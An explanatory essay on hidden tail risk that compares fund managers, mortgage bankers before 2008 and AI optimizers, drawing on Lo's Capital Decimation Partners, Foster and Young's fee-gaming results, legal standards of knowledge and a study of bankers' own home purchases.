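# Deliberate and Unwitting Hidden Tail Risk: Human Traders and AI Optimizers Compared

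## What hidden tail risk is, and what it means to take it knowingly

Hidden tail risk is exposure to a rare, very large loss that does not show in the results observed so far. The "tail" is the thin edge of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. A fund, a bank desk or a computer program can report steady gains for years while carrying such a risk, and often those gains are payment for agreeing to bear the loss if the bad event happens. Adding this kind of exposure to a strategy, on purpose or not, is called loading on tail risk. The familiar cases are fund managers and bankers, who act for a principal, meaning the investor, employer or public whose money is at stake. AI systems trained to score well on some measure can end up with the same payoff. In either setting, good results don't show whether whoever runs the strategy knows what risk it carries.

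### A fund that gains 3% a quarter

Take a fund that gains 3% in a normal quarter and has a 2% chance each quarter of losing the whole stake. Its expected return per quarter is

0.98 × 3% − 0.02 × 100% = 2.94% − 2% = 0.94%.

That is positive, though less than a third of what investors see in a normal quarter. The chance of twenty normal quarters in a row, or five years, is 0.98^20, about 67%. An investor who put in $100 then holds about $181. In the remaining third of cases, the investor holds nothing.

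The Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of performance, makes matters worse because it favours smooth returns. It divides a fund's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. Over five years without the rare loss, this fund's returns do not vary at all, so the ratio has no upper limit. Counting the loss at its true probability raises the standard deviation to about 14% a quarter and lowers the quarterly ratio (taking the risk-free rate as zero) to about 0.07, which is poor.

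An investor also can't infer much about the odds of ruin from the clean record. If the chance of ruin were 3% a quarter instead of 2%, the fund would lose money on average, but it would still have a 54% chance of five clean years. An investor who saw only the returns could not tell whether the fund makes or loses money on average.

The usual way to build such a payoff is to sell insurance or something that works like it, such as a put option, which gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a set price. If that price is well below today's, the option is "out of the money". It pays only after a sharp fall, and most of the time the seller keeps the fee. *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, a course page, describes a fund that sells such puts every month and holds its assets in Treasuries. The fund's Sharpe ratio is very good even though its returns are badly lopsided towards losses.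 Its returns are also less smooth than the example fund's, and even excluding the bust, the worst 1% average a loss of 37%, so some of the risk is visible in a long enough record of put selling.

### Three questions and four states

Whether an agent "knows" about a hidden tail risk involves three questions. Does it represent the rare loss? Does that representation affect its choice? Does it act to keep the principal from seeing the risk?

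A person represents the loss if they have some belief about it, however vague. For a machine, "represent" must mean something weaker, namely that some internal state stands for the loss and could influence the machine's choices. A program that has processed only returns from calm quarters has no such state.

An agent can represent a risk without that representation influencing its decision. A manager may know that a crash would wipe out the fund but sell the options only because the firm's formula calls for it, so he would have sold them even without that knowledge. Most people would still blame him, but a penalty that works by changing his mind about the crash would not change what he sells.

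A smooth record hides the risk from investors even when no one acts to conceal it. Concealment is strategic when an agent who knows of a risk acts to keep the principal from seeing it, for instance by leaving the options out of the quarterly letter.

The answers give four states that matter in practice, though they do not cover every combination.

| State | Represents the rare loss? | Does that affect the choice? | Hides it from the principal? |
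|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | No | No | No |
| Reckless | Suspects it and does not look | Yes, if only by keeping the agent from checking | Has little definite to hide |
| Knowing but open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowing and concealed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, knowingly takes on tail risk by insuring against catastrophes, and he tells shareholders about it. According to BusinessLIVE's *Buffett says Berkshire can handle $400 billion mega-catastrophe* (2018), he told them that a disaster costing insurers $400 billion had odds of about 2% in any year. Berkshire's share would be about $12 billion, which a year's profit from its other businesses would more than cover. Carrier Management (2025) reported his later warning to shareholders that "a truly staggering insurance loss will occur" some day. Shareholders have therefore been told about a possible loss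 that the accounts don't show in a year without a disaster.

Buffett's case also shows why knowing about a tail risk is not enough to make taking it objectionable. From here on, deliberate loading means that the agent represents the rare loss and takes the exposure anyway, because it keeps the gains and others bear most of the loss. Berkshire bears its $12 billion loss itself, so its exposure is not deliberate loading in this sense. A manager who discloses a 2% chance of ruin in the prospectus, collects a fee every good quarter and owes nothing after the bad one is loading deliberately, despite the disclosure. Unwitting loading is exposure that the agent does not represent at all.

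### The law's scale

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind. A person brings about a result purposely if it is their conscious aim, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person fails to perceive such a risk when they should have. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross lapse.

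The manager of the example fund knows the odds, but he does not knowingly ruin his investors this quarter in the Code's sense, because a 2% chance is nowhere near practical certainty. He does know that the exposure exists, and the Code treats awareness of what one is doing separately from awareness of what will result. As to the ruin itself, he is at most reckless, and only if the risk is unjustifiable, which a properly priced and covered insurance risk normally is not. Whether he knowingly ruins them also depends on the time span, since the chance of ruin over fifty years is about 98%. "Knowing" in the table above therefore means knowing of the exposure, not expecting the loss, and a criminal lawyer would call much of it recklessness.

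Someone who suspects a risk but does not look for it is harder to classify. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French rival's deep fryer from a model made for sale outside the United States, which had no U.S. patent markings. It then hired an attorney to check for patents without mentioning that the design was a copy. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk does not meet this standard.

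On that test, a fund manager who suspects that a crash would destroy the fund but never gets round to checking is reckless. One who tells the risk department to leave the options out of its stress test is wilfully blind, and the law treats him much as if he had known. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. A sincere false belief therefore rules out knowledge even when the belief is convenient, and much of the argument over bankers before 2008 is about whether their beliefs were sincere.

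### Events that nobody could have described

All of this assumes that someone could have described the event beforehand. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) sort large shocks by how much people knew in advance. With a white swan, people know the event and can estimate its odds. With a grey swan, they know the event is possible but not how likely it is. A black swan is an event that nobody had thought possible, or whose meaning everyone had badly misunderstood. Barth and Schreft object to calling black swans tail events, because a tail is part of a probability distribution, and nobody can specify that distribution without a roughly correct model of causes.

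The example fund's tail risk is a white swan by construction, while a put seller who is unsure of the odds of a crash faces a grey swan. If the risk is a true black swan, the agent, the principal and the regulator are all equally unaware of it, so nobody is concealing it.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone took a hidden tail risk knowingly. Barth and Schreft discuss AIG, an insurer that sold credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a bond defaults) on mortgage securities because it wrongly thought a nationwide housing collapse improbable. AIG had therefore considered the possibility, yet Barth and Schreft class the crisis of 2008–09 as a black swan. Someone who applies that label to every banker assumes, without looking at the evidence, that none of them knew about the risk.

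Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", used it more loosely, so that whether an event is one depends on the observer. His example, which Barth and Schreft cite, is the September 11 attacks, which were a black swan for many people but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft want a definition free of that subjectivity because they are designing policy for the whole financial system. Taleb's version is more useful for working out who knew what, because a crash can completely surprise investors even when the manager had anticipated it.

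### Incentive and selection

A strategy with large tail risk can spread through incentives or selection. An incentive gives an agent a reason to adopt the strategy. For example, a manager may sell options because he sees that he keeps a share of the profit from every good quarter and pays nothing back after a bad one. Selection keeps and copies whatever scored well, whether or not anyone has a reason to take the risk.

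*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives the classic account of selection in economics, in which realised profits determine which firms survive, whatever their owners intended. Similarly, plants grow on the sunny side of a building without any intent, because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Alchian also imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an onlooker might mistake their luck for foresight.

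The same reasoning applies to funds. Suppose 1,000 managers choose strategies blindly. A hundred choose the example fund's strategy, and 900 choose a safe one that always earns 1% a quarter. The safe strategy has a slightly higher average quarterly return, 1% against 0.94%. After five years, about 67 of the hundred risky funds survive, each up 81%, while the safe funds are up 22%. An investor who buys any of the top fifty performers therefore takes on hidden tail risk, even if none of the managers knows it is there.

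Alchian argues that under uncertainty firms copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, and that some pick up features they never sought. A newcomer who copies the leading funds can therefore take on tail risk without ever thinking about a crash.

The example fund's loss takes an average of fifty quarters, or twelve and a half years, to arrive. Ranking funds over five years therefore rewards hidden tail risk, whereas over a century almost every fund that took it would have failed. Selection pressure (any process that keeps and copies what scored well) favours hidden tail risk when it works faster than the loss arrives.

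Alchian accepted that people plan, but held that foresight is sufficient rather than necessary for success. The presence of many funds with hidden tail risk is therefore weak evidence about whether their managers took it knowingly. Economists have also shown that an unskilled manager can deliberately imitate a skilled manager's track record, so the same record can result from design or luck.

### Optimizers, rewards and policies

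Machine learning relies heavily on selection. An optimizer is a procedure or system that searches for actions or strategies that score high on a stated measure. It can be as simple as a script that tries 10,000 trading rules on past prices and keeps the best one. The textbook chapter *RL intro* describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. The learned rule that maps situations to actions is called the policy, and it can be a lookup table or a large neural network.

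"Reward" is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. The word is slightly misleading because the policy need not represent that number, let alone have it as a goal. A bonus affects a trader who thinks about it, whereas a reward affects a policy because the training procedure changes the policy's internals after each trial. A sufficiently capable policy may also model its surroundings, including how people score it, and the reward could then act more like an incentive. Whether this happens in a given system is an empirical question.

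Whether an AI takes a risk knowingly is also hard to measure. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that it is unclear what "intent" would mean for a model, and whether to examine the model's state or that of the person who delegated the decision to it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes a proposal by Abbott and Sarch that an artificial agent knows a fact when the fact is practically certain for that agent. This suits older symbolic programs, which reason over explicit statements, better than neural networks, which have no list of statements to inspect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computes how likely an agent's policy is to reach given states of the world. Because it does not model the agent's beliefs, it claims only to find evidence of intention. For a trading policy with hidden tail risk, such evidence could show that the policy reliably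 takes on the exposure, but not whether anything inside the policy represents the crash.

A company can be reckless even when its AI system takes a risk unwittingly. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would call a firm reckless if it deployed a high-stakes AI system with no validation procedure. It treats a firm as negligent if the firm never built the means to discover a flaw, such as one in a diagnostic system trained mainly on one demographic group.

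The right remedy depends on whether a trader or AI system takes hidden tail risk knowingly. Researchers still dispute whether the people who ran mortgage businesses before 2008 understood the risks they were carrying. The AI cases range from blind search to language models that can explain tail risk fluently when asked. Holding back a bonus for ten years may stop a manager who deliberately takes tail risk, but it has no effect on a search procedure. Adding a crash to the data may fix the search procedure, but it gives no new information to a manager who already knew a crash could happen.

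## The fund manager who sells crash insurance on purpose

The standard example of deliberately taking on hidden tail risk is Capital Decimation Partners, a fund that Lo (2001) invented in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* to show how easily a track record can mislead. The fund only sells insurance against stock market crashes, so anyone running it would know the risk.

### Capital Decimation Partners

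The fund starts with $10 million. Every month from January 1992 to December 1999, it sells put options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at actual market prices. The options expire within three months, and their strike, or set price, is about 7% below the current index. The exchange requires option sellers to post collateral, which limits how many options the fund can sell.

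The fund makes its first trade on 20 December 1991, with the index at 387. It sells 2,300 option contracts with a strike of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index, and each contract covers 100 units. Four weeks later the index is at 419, the same options cost $1.125, and the fund is up $805,000, or 8.1%. In March they expire worthless. If the index had fallen just over 19% from 387 by then, this one trade would have lost the whole $10 million. The S&P 500 fell about 20% in a single day in October 1987, four years before Lo's simulation starts.

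| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $1 at the end | about $27 | about $3.70 |

The fund's worst stretch came in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its government debt. It lost nearly a third of its value in those two months, made all of it back by the end of November, and finished the year up 87.3%. The manager survived because the market did not fall far enough to ruin him, but investors could easily have concluded that he was good in a crisis.

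A wary investor might ask to see what the fund holds. Lo addresses this case with a second hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which trades 500 securities, and he prints six months of its weekly positions in one of them. The fund uses delta hedging, a formula for reproducing an option's gains and losses by trading the share itself. Here it copies the position of someone who has sold a put on 10 million shares with a strike of $25. The formula makes the fund buy when the share price falls and sell when it rises, which looks like bargain hunting. When the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, for example, the holding jumps from 5,850 shares to 33,013. No option appears in the list of holdings. A manager who chooses this version so that investors won't recognise the trade is practising strategic concealment.

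Lo calls selling such puts a well-known trick of unscrupulous hedge fund managers, though he doesn't name any. His simulation shows that the trick would have worked on real prices, but not how many people used it.

### What the manager stands to gain

A motive is easier to document. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that changes in how financiers are paid had made concealed tail risk attractive. Rajan, then research director at the International Monetary Fund, presented the argument to central bankers at *The Greenspan Era*, a symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

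According to Rajan, bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned largely fixed salaries and had little to gain from taking risks. Modern investment managers earn more when returns are high and when their fund is bigger. Investors put a lot of new money into funds that have beaten the market, but they are slow to leave funds that disappoint. Both effects make pay convex, meaning it rises more after a good result than it falls after an equally bad one. A manager with convex pay therefore gains from taking risks even if those risks earn the fund nothing on average.

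Investors also compare managers with their peers, so a manager wants extra return without visible extra risk. Rajan argues that tail risk is the easiest kind to hide from someone who sees only periodic reports. His examples include insurance companies and pension funds that had begun selling guarantees against corporate defaults, and a group of supposedly riskless American money market funds. These funds used risky derivatives to raise their returns and nearly lost investors' principal when interest rates rose quickly in 1994.

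Rajan says that investors can judge managers' true performance only over a period far longer than the one over which managers earn their pay. Lo calculates, for example, that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate a 5% yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point.

At Jackson Hole, one participant objected that the old system was no better, because banks had rewarded their managers for making more loans (Kansas City Fed, *General Discussion*, 2005). That is a fair complaint about Rajan's history, but it doesn't refute the incentive he described for modern managers. A bigger limitation for this comparison is that Rajan shows why a manager would want hidden tail risk, but not that any particular manager knew he had it. He allows that the insurers and pension funds selling guarantees may have believed they were hedged.

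### Imitating skill with a fair bet

Lo showed that one particular trade could produce a brilliant record. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved more generally that a manager with no skill can, with an easily calculated probability, imitate the record of any skilled manager without knowing how the skilled manager achieves it.

Suppose a skilled manager beats the safe rate of interest by 10% every year. An unskilled manager, meaning one whose strategies never beat the safe rate on average, wants the same record. He keeps the fund in government bonds and bets all of it once a year. The bet uses a simple put that pays one dollar if the index ends below the strike and nothing otherwise.

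He picks a strike at which this option costs one eleventh of a dollar, about 9 cents. If the fund holds $100, he sells 110 options and collects $10, so the fund now has $110. If the index ends below the strike, the fund pays out all $110 and has nothing left. If the index ends above the strike, the fund keeps the $110 and has beaten the bonds by 10%.

The price gives the odds. If one eleventh of a dollar is a fair price for a chance of one dollar, the chance must be one in eleven, and the manager wins with probability 10/11. His average result is 10/11 × $110 = $100, no better than the bonds alone. The same reasoning works for any target. To multiply the fund by 1 + a with a fair bet, he must accept a winning probability p for which

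p × (1 + a) = 1, so p = 1/(1 + a).

In practice the odds are slightly better than this. Shares tend to earn more than bonds, so the index falls below the strike a little less often than the option's price implies. Foster and Young therefore state the probability as a minimum.

To beat the safe rate by 10% for five years running, the manager has to win five such bets. The probability is

(1/1.1)^5 = 1/1.61 ≈ 62%.

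Over ten years it is 38.6%. If the returns he wants to copy vary from year to year, he adjusts the strike each year and multiplies the yearly probabilities together. No other sequence of fair bets would give him a better chance. If he finished 61% ahead of the bonds more than 62% of the time, he would beat the bonds on average, and the bets would not have been fair.

The example fund made a small profit on average. Foster and Young's imitator adds no value, but still has a better than even chance of five excellent years.

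The imitator also collects fees. Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profit above some benchmark. For a $100 million fund run over ten years with a safe rate of 5%, Foster and Young calculate that the imitator can expect to earn somewhat over $40 million, while a manager who can actually beat the safe rate by 10% a year can expect more than $80 million. The skilled manager earns more because his fund actually grows. Per dollar of expected value in the fund, the imitator earns at least as much.

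### Why pay based on returns can't separate them

Until the crash, the imitator's returns are identical to the skilled manager's, so a pay scheme based only on returns has to give the imitator any bonus it gives the skilled manager. The scheme can treat them differently only after a crash. Foster and Young examine the usual proposals for reform and find that each fails for some version of this reason.

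Many contracts have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The imitator still collects a bonus every year, because the fund keeps reaching new peaks until it loses everything.

Postponing the bonus does not deter the manager here, because the fake returns compound. A longer wait lowers his chance of being paid but raises the payment correspondingly. Suppose the manager of the $100 million fund has to wait ten years for his 20%. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, it will have grown to $352 million and his bonus will be about $43 million. Foster and Young's working paper gives $43 million as the expected bonus, apparently by mistake, since that is the amount payable if the fund survives. The expected bonus is about $17 million, which is still a lot of money for a manager who has added nothing, and he collects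 the 2% fee in the meantime.

This assumes the manager is patient and indifferent to risk. A cautious manager might not want a 61% chance of losing his bonus. Foster and Young reply that he can start several funds under separate names and make independent bets in each, so his total income is close to the average.

Making the manager put his own money in the fund doesn't help either. The bet is fair, so on average his own stake neither gains nor loses, and he still collects fees on everyone else's. He may also be able to offset his personal exposure with trades elsewhere.

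A clawback takes back bonuses already paid if losses appear later. If it takes back only those bonuses, the imitator can at worst end up with nothing, which is where he started. To leave him worse off than that, investors must impose a penalty beyond the bonuses, and to be sure of collecting it they must hold the money in advance.

Suppose both managers must deposit $10 million for five years, forfeited if the fund crashes. The skilled manager never crashes, but he can't invest the deposit himself. At 10% a year above the safe rate it would have earned him an extra $6.1 million, so he signs only if the fees are worth more than that. The imitator has no better use for the money, but has a 38% chance of losing it. He signs if

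62% × fees > 38% × $10 million,

which again means fees of more than $6.1 million. The two thresholds are the same for any deposit and any target return, so a penalty large enough to keep out the imitator keeps out the skilled manager as well.

That exact match holds only if both managers are indifferent to risk and the skilled manager could otherwise earn his full return on the deposit. If his strategy had no room for more money, the deposit would cost him less and a penalty could separate the two. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), claims more broadly that imitators can capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled managers, even under postponed fees, clawbacks and penalties. It also notes that some performance measures, unlike pay schemes, are immune to manipulation.

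The result changes if investors can see what the manager is doing. Anyone who learns that a $100 bond fund has sold 110 of these options can tell, without a long track record, that it could be wiped out. Foster and Young concede that their simple strategy might not get past an auditor, though a manager could easily disguise it, as Lo's second fund illustrates. Investors would then need to know the trading rule as well as the current holdings. Honest managers also have reason to keep the rule secret, because competitors could copy it, so an unwillingness to disclose it is poor evidence of guilt.

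### Contracts that move the payday

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, the manager can secretly add a zero-profit gamble of any shape to the fund's trades to look more skilled than she is. In a simplified version of the model, her best choice is hidden tail risk, where she sells disaster insurance and adds random noise to the income so that investors can't work out what she has sold.

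The proposed remedy is a long-term contract in which the payment date depends on the manager's cumulative performance. The promised amount changes over time so that it is always at least what she could get by leaving, and she has no reason to renegotiate. The contract relies on a gamble improving her reputation only temporarily, since her true skill shows in the long run. It arranges her pay so that she gains nothing from the temporary improvement.

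The contract has a different task in each paper, which is why this result seems to contradict Foster and Young's. In Foster and Young's model, managers differ in skill from the start, and the contract has to attract the skilled ones and deter the rest. In Makarov and Plantin's model, the manager and her investors both learn how skilled she is by watching her returns. The contract only has to make gambling pointless for her. If she turns out to have no skill, she can report mediocre returns and investors will move their money elsewhere, so the contract doesn't have to screen her out.

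The two papers also treat the timing of pay differently. In Foster and Young's example of a postponed bonus, the date is fixed in advance and the payment grows with the fake returns, so the imitator can aim for that date. In Makarov and Plantin's model, both the date and the amount depend on the manager's record. For this to work, investors must be able to withhold pay for as long as necessary, and the manager must still value it when it comes. Impatience is one of the conditions that make gambling more likely in their model.

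Makarov and Plantin find that an ordinary high-water mark removes a manager's incentive to gamble as long as investors don't add or withdraw money in response to results. When investors do, the high-water mark generally stops working, because a good record brings in new money on which the manager earns fees.

Theory gives little guidance on which managers to suspect, because its predictions conflict. Rajan expected the temptation to be strongest in young, small funds with little to lose. Makarov and Plantin's model points to "fallen stars", managers who showed promise and then disappointed. In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015), the funds that expose their investors to tail risk are still stars.

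### The manager who believes in his own skill

The imitator in Foster and Young's story knows that he has no skill. Suppose another manager sells the same options at the same prices because he sincerely thinks the market exaggerates the danger of a crash. The 62% is calculated from the price of the options and the number sold, not from his opinion, so he has the same chance of five perfect years and loses the same amount if he is wrong. As Foster and Young point out, it hardly matters to investors whether the manager is a con artist or is fooling himself.

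A manager's beliefs affect whether he accepts a penalty, but that doesn't help investors either. A manager who wrongly thinks he can beat the safe rate by 10% a year also thinks he could earn an extra $6.1 million on his $10 million deposit. He asks for the same fees as the skilled manager and the imitator, and signs the same contract.

*Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps*, accepted for publication in 2022, finds that option-like pay can reward managers for leaving sudden market falls out of their calculations, especially if they expect to stay only a few years. A manager may leave out these falls cynically, or may never have thought about them.

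It is also hard to tell from a real fund's returns whether its manager took on tail risk deliberately. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that many equity hedge funds have returns resembling those of a put seller, but add that this doesn't prove the managers intended it. Victor Niederhoffer, a well-known fund manager, sold index puts until a market fall wiped out his funds. In a letter to investors, reprinted in *Option Strategies*, he admitted, "We took risks. We were successful for a long time." He evidently knew he was taking risks, but a manager who didn't know could have produced the same years of good returns.

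## Mortgage bankers before 2008: what they knew and what they did with their own money

A clean track record can't show whether a fund manager knew he was selling crash insurance, but the people who ran the American mortgage business before 2008 left other evidence of what they knew. A commission that Congress set up took testimony about their firms, investors who sued those firms obtained e-mails, and public records list the houses individual managers bought and sold for themselves.

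Mortgage bankers in securitization bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold investors securities funded by the borrowers' monthly payments. Those payments came in steadily while house prices rose. Across twenty large American cities, prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. The tail risk in these securities was a nationwide fall in house prices. Many people believe that the bankers saw it coming and carried on because they kept the bonuses while others bore the losses. If so, this was deliberate loading of tail risk on an enormous scale.

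### What the inquiries found

In *FCIC Final Report Conclusions*, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed people rather than "computer models gone haywire". It said the "captains of finance" had ignored warnings and had failed to question, understand and manage the risks. Ignoring a warning implies having heard it, but a person who doesn't understand a risk hasn't taken it knowingly.

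Only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report, all of them Democrats, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) quotes both sides. The majority wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". A dissenting report replied that anyone who searches for warning signs will find some, and that "they are most visible in hindsight".

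The most concrete evidence of what bankers knew comes from Clayton Holdings, which checked mortgages for investment banks and other buyers. Its former president, Keith Johnson, testified that it had reviewed more than 911,000 loans between the start of 2006 and mid-2007 for clients such as Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs. HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* reported that only 54% of those loans met the kind of standards the banks advertised to investors.

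A law firm that acts for investors, and so has an interest in the matter, gives a further breakdown in *Wall Street Knew 28% of the Loans Behind Mortgage Backed Securities*. It puts the outright failures at 28% of the loans, which leaves 18% that fell short in some lesser way. About 40% of the outright failures went into the pools anyway. Applied to all the loans that Clayton reviewed, that comes to

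911,000 × 28% × 40% ≈ 102,000 loans.

The bank had paid to have each of these loans checked, and sold it even though it failed. Investors did not see the results. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, testified that Clayton's reports belonged to its clients and went only to them, according to HuffPost. A bank that advertised its lending standards while holding such a report was practising strategic concealment.

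Beal also acknowledged that Clayton checked only about a tenth of the loans its clients were considering buying, so the banks might have accepted as many as a million bad ones. That figure appears to be the 102,000 multiplied by ten. If so, Clayton never saw about nine-tenths of the million, and the banks' state of mind about those loans was different. Phil Angelides, the commission's chairman, suggested that nobody at the banks had examined those loans either, and Johnson agreed.

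If 28% of a large sample fails, and the sample is at all typical, a pool of 5,000 unchecked loans will contain about 1,400 failures. A bank in that position could not tell which of the unchecked loans were bad, but anyone who read the reports and thought about them would have been nearly certain that many were. This comes close to wilful blindness, although a bank may have kept its sample small only to save money.

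Johnson said that the three big credit rating agencies, which graded the securities for investors, had also turned down Clayton's evidence about the loans. He had run Clayton, so he had a reason to stress the importance of its evidence.

Some lenders knew their loans had problems without an outside firm telling them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, describes how Washington Mutual, a large mortgage bank, and its lending arm Long Beach accepted applications without verifying the borrower's income and tolerated loans with fraudulent or mistaken information about the borrower.

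A later version of the economists' paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013), refers to lawsuits that turned up e-mails in which people described mortgage securities as garbage. Most of these people worked on collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which repackage slices of other securities. The evidence in a case against Deutsche Bank included a trader's 2005 parody of the song "Ice Ice Baby", in which he urged colleagues to keep issuing CDOs "even if the housing bubble looms". The parody matters more than the insults because it mentions the market as a whole. It shows that at least one trader had thought of a housing bubble in 2005 and expected his readers to get the joke, but we can't tell from it whether he thought prices would really crash.

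### Bad loans and falling prices

A banker can know that a loan is bad without expecting to lose much on it, because a default is expensive mainly when house prices have fallen. Suppose a bank lends $190,000 on a $200,000 house to a borrower who has invented his income. If house prices rise by 10%, the house is worth $220,000, and when the borrower stops paying, the bank can sell it and get all its money back. If prices fall by 30%, the house is worth $140,000 and the bank loses $50,000, more than a quarter of the loan, before any legal costs.

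A banker who believed that house prices never fell nationally could therefore have bought thousands of loans that he knew to be bad and expected only modest losses. Many people in the industry seem to have believed this. Cheng and his co-authors cite Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2011), in which prominent Wall Street traders did not think that prices could fall nationwide at once. Banks' models encouraged the belief because they relied on data from a time when local housing markets moved largely independently. The spread of easy credit had since made all of these markets depend on the same supply of loans.

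Academic studies of lending are similarly limited as evidence of what lenders knew. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compared borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620, a cut-off that many lenders used as a rule of thumb. Cheng and colleagues report that loans made between 2001 and 2006 to borrowers just above the cut-off were 10% to 25% more likely to default than loans to those just below it, even though the higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. Lenders probably checked these loans less carefully because they could sell them more easily. The result is good evidence that selling loans weakened the incentive to be careful, but it is poor evidence that anyone knew what was in the pools, because a lender who checks less also knows less.

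False descriptions of loans would be more damning than careless checks, because anyone who deliberately misdescribes a loan must know what it is really like. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2013) examines this issue in mortgage securities. Even deliberate misdescription would show that bankers knew about the loans, not that they knew house prices were about to fall.

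So the same banker could be in two of the four states at once, knowingly concealing the quality of the loans while unaware of the crash that would make it matter. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue from their evidence that if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider collapse in housing.

### Using houses to test beliefs

That evidence comes from the published version of the paper. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses bankers' purchases and sales of their own homes to study their beliefs about house prices, apart from their incentives at work. A banker who sells a bad security may collect a bonus and leave the loss to someone else, but if he buys a house that falls in value, he bears most of the loss himself.

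The study tests the claim that people in the mortgage business were fully aware, during the boom, that a large housing crash was likely and imminent. The researchers sampled from the list of 1,760 people registered for the industry's largest conference, in Las Vegas in early 2006. They drew names mostly at random but deliberately took more from 17 prominent firms, including Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and AIG. They then excluded people who worked on things like credit card loans, or whom they could not identify in public records, which left 400 of the 613 names.

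Most of the 400 were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, and 23 of the 400 came from Washington Mutual. The group included 239 people who worked on the buy side, for investors, and 161 who worked on the sell side, for issuers.

They compared these securitization managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing:

- 400 equity analysts who covered companies in the S&P 500 but not housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom.
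- 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

The economists used deeds and tax records to reconstruct each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. Selling a home or moving to a cheaper one between 2004 and 2006 would be evidence that a manager had timed the market. This is a demanding test because moving is expensive and even someone who is sure of a crash may not know when it will come. Being cautious was easier, since a manager only had to avoid buying a second home or trading up to a more expensive one. The economists left first homes out of the test for caution because people often buy them when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market.

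### What the managers bought and sold

The table shows the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in each year of the boom. A sale counts only if the owner did not replace the home within six months.

| Per 100 homeowners | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold a home** | | | |
| Securitization managers | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Equity analysts | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Lawyers | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
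| **Bought a second home or traded up** | | | |
| Securitization managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Equity analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The managers sold homes less often than the analysts in all three years, so there is no sign that they timed the market. They also showed no sign of caution, since they bought second homes or traded up more often than both other groups every year, and most often in 2005, close to the peak.

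It is less certain that the managers were bolder than other people. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues find that the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, a statistically significant gap. The adjusted gaps in 2004 and 2006 are not significant, nor is the gap with the lawyers in any of the three years. Grouping the years in pairs gives stronger evidence of a gap with the analysts from 2002 to 2007. But among managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the gap for 2004–2005 shrinks to 2.5 and is no longer significant. It is safer to conclude only that the managers were no more careful than people who knew less about mortgages.

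House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006, against about 110% in New York, and fell about twice as far afterwards. In 2004–2005, managers in Southern California made 21.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts in the same region, while the gap in New York was 5.5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the managers had recognised the bubble, since those in Southern California should then have been more careful. The Californian figure rests on only 52 people, so its exact size is unreliable.

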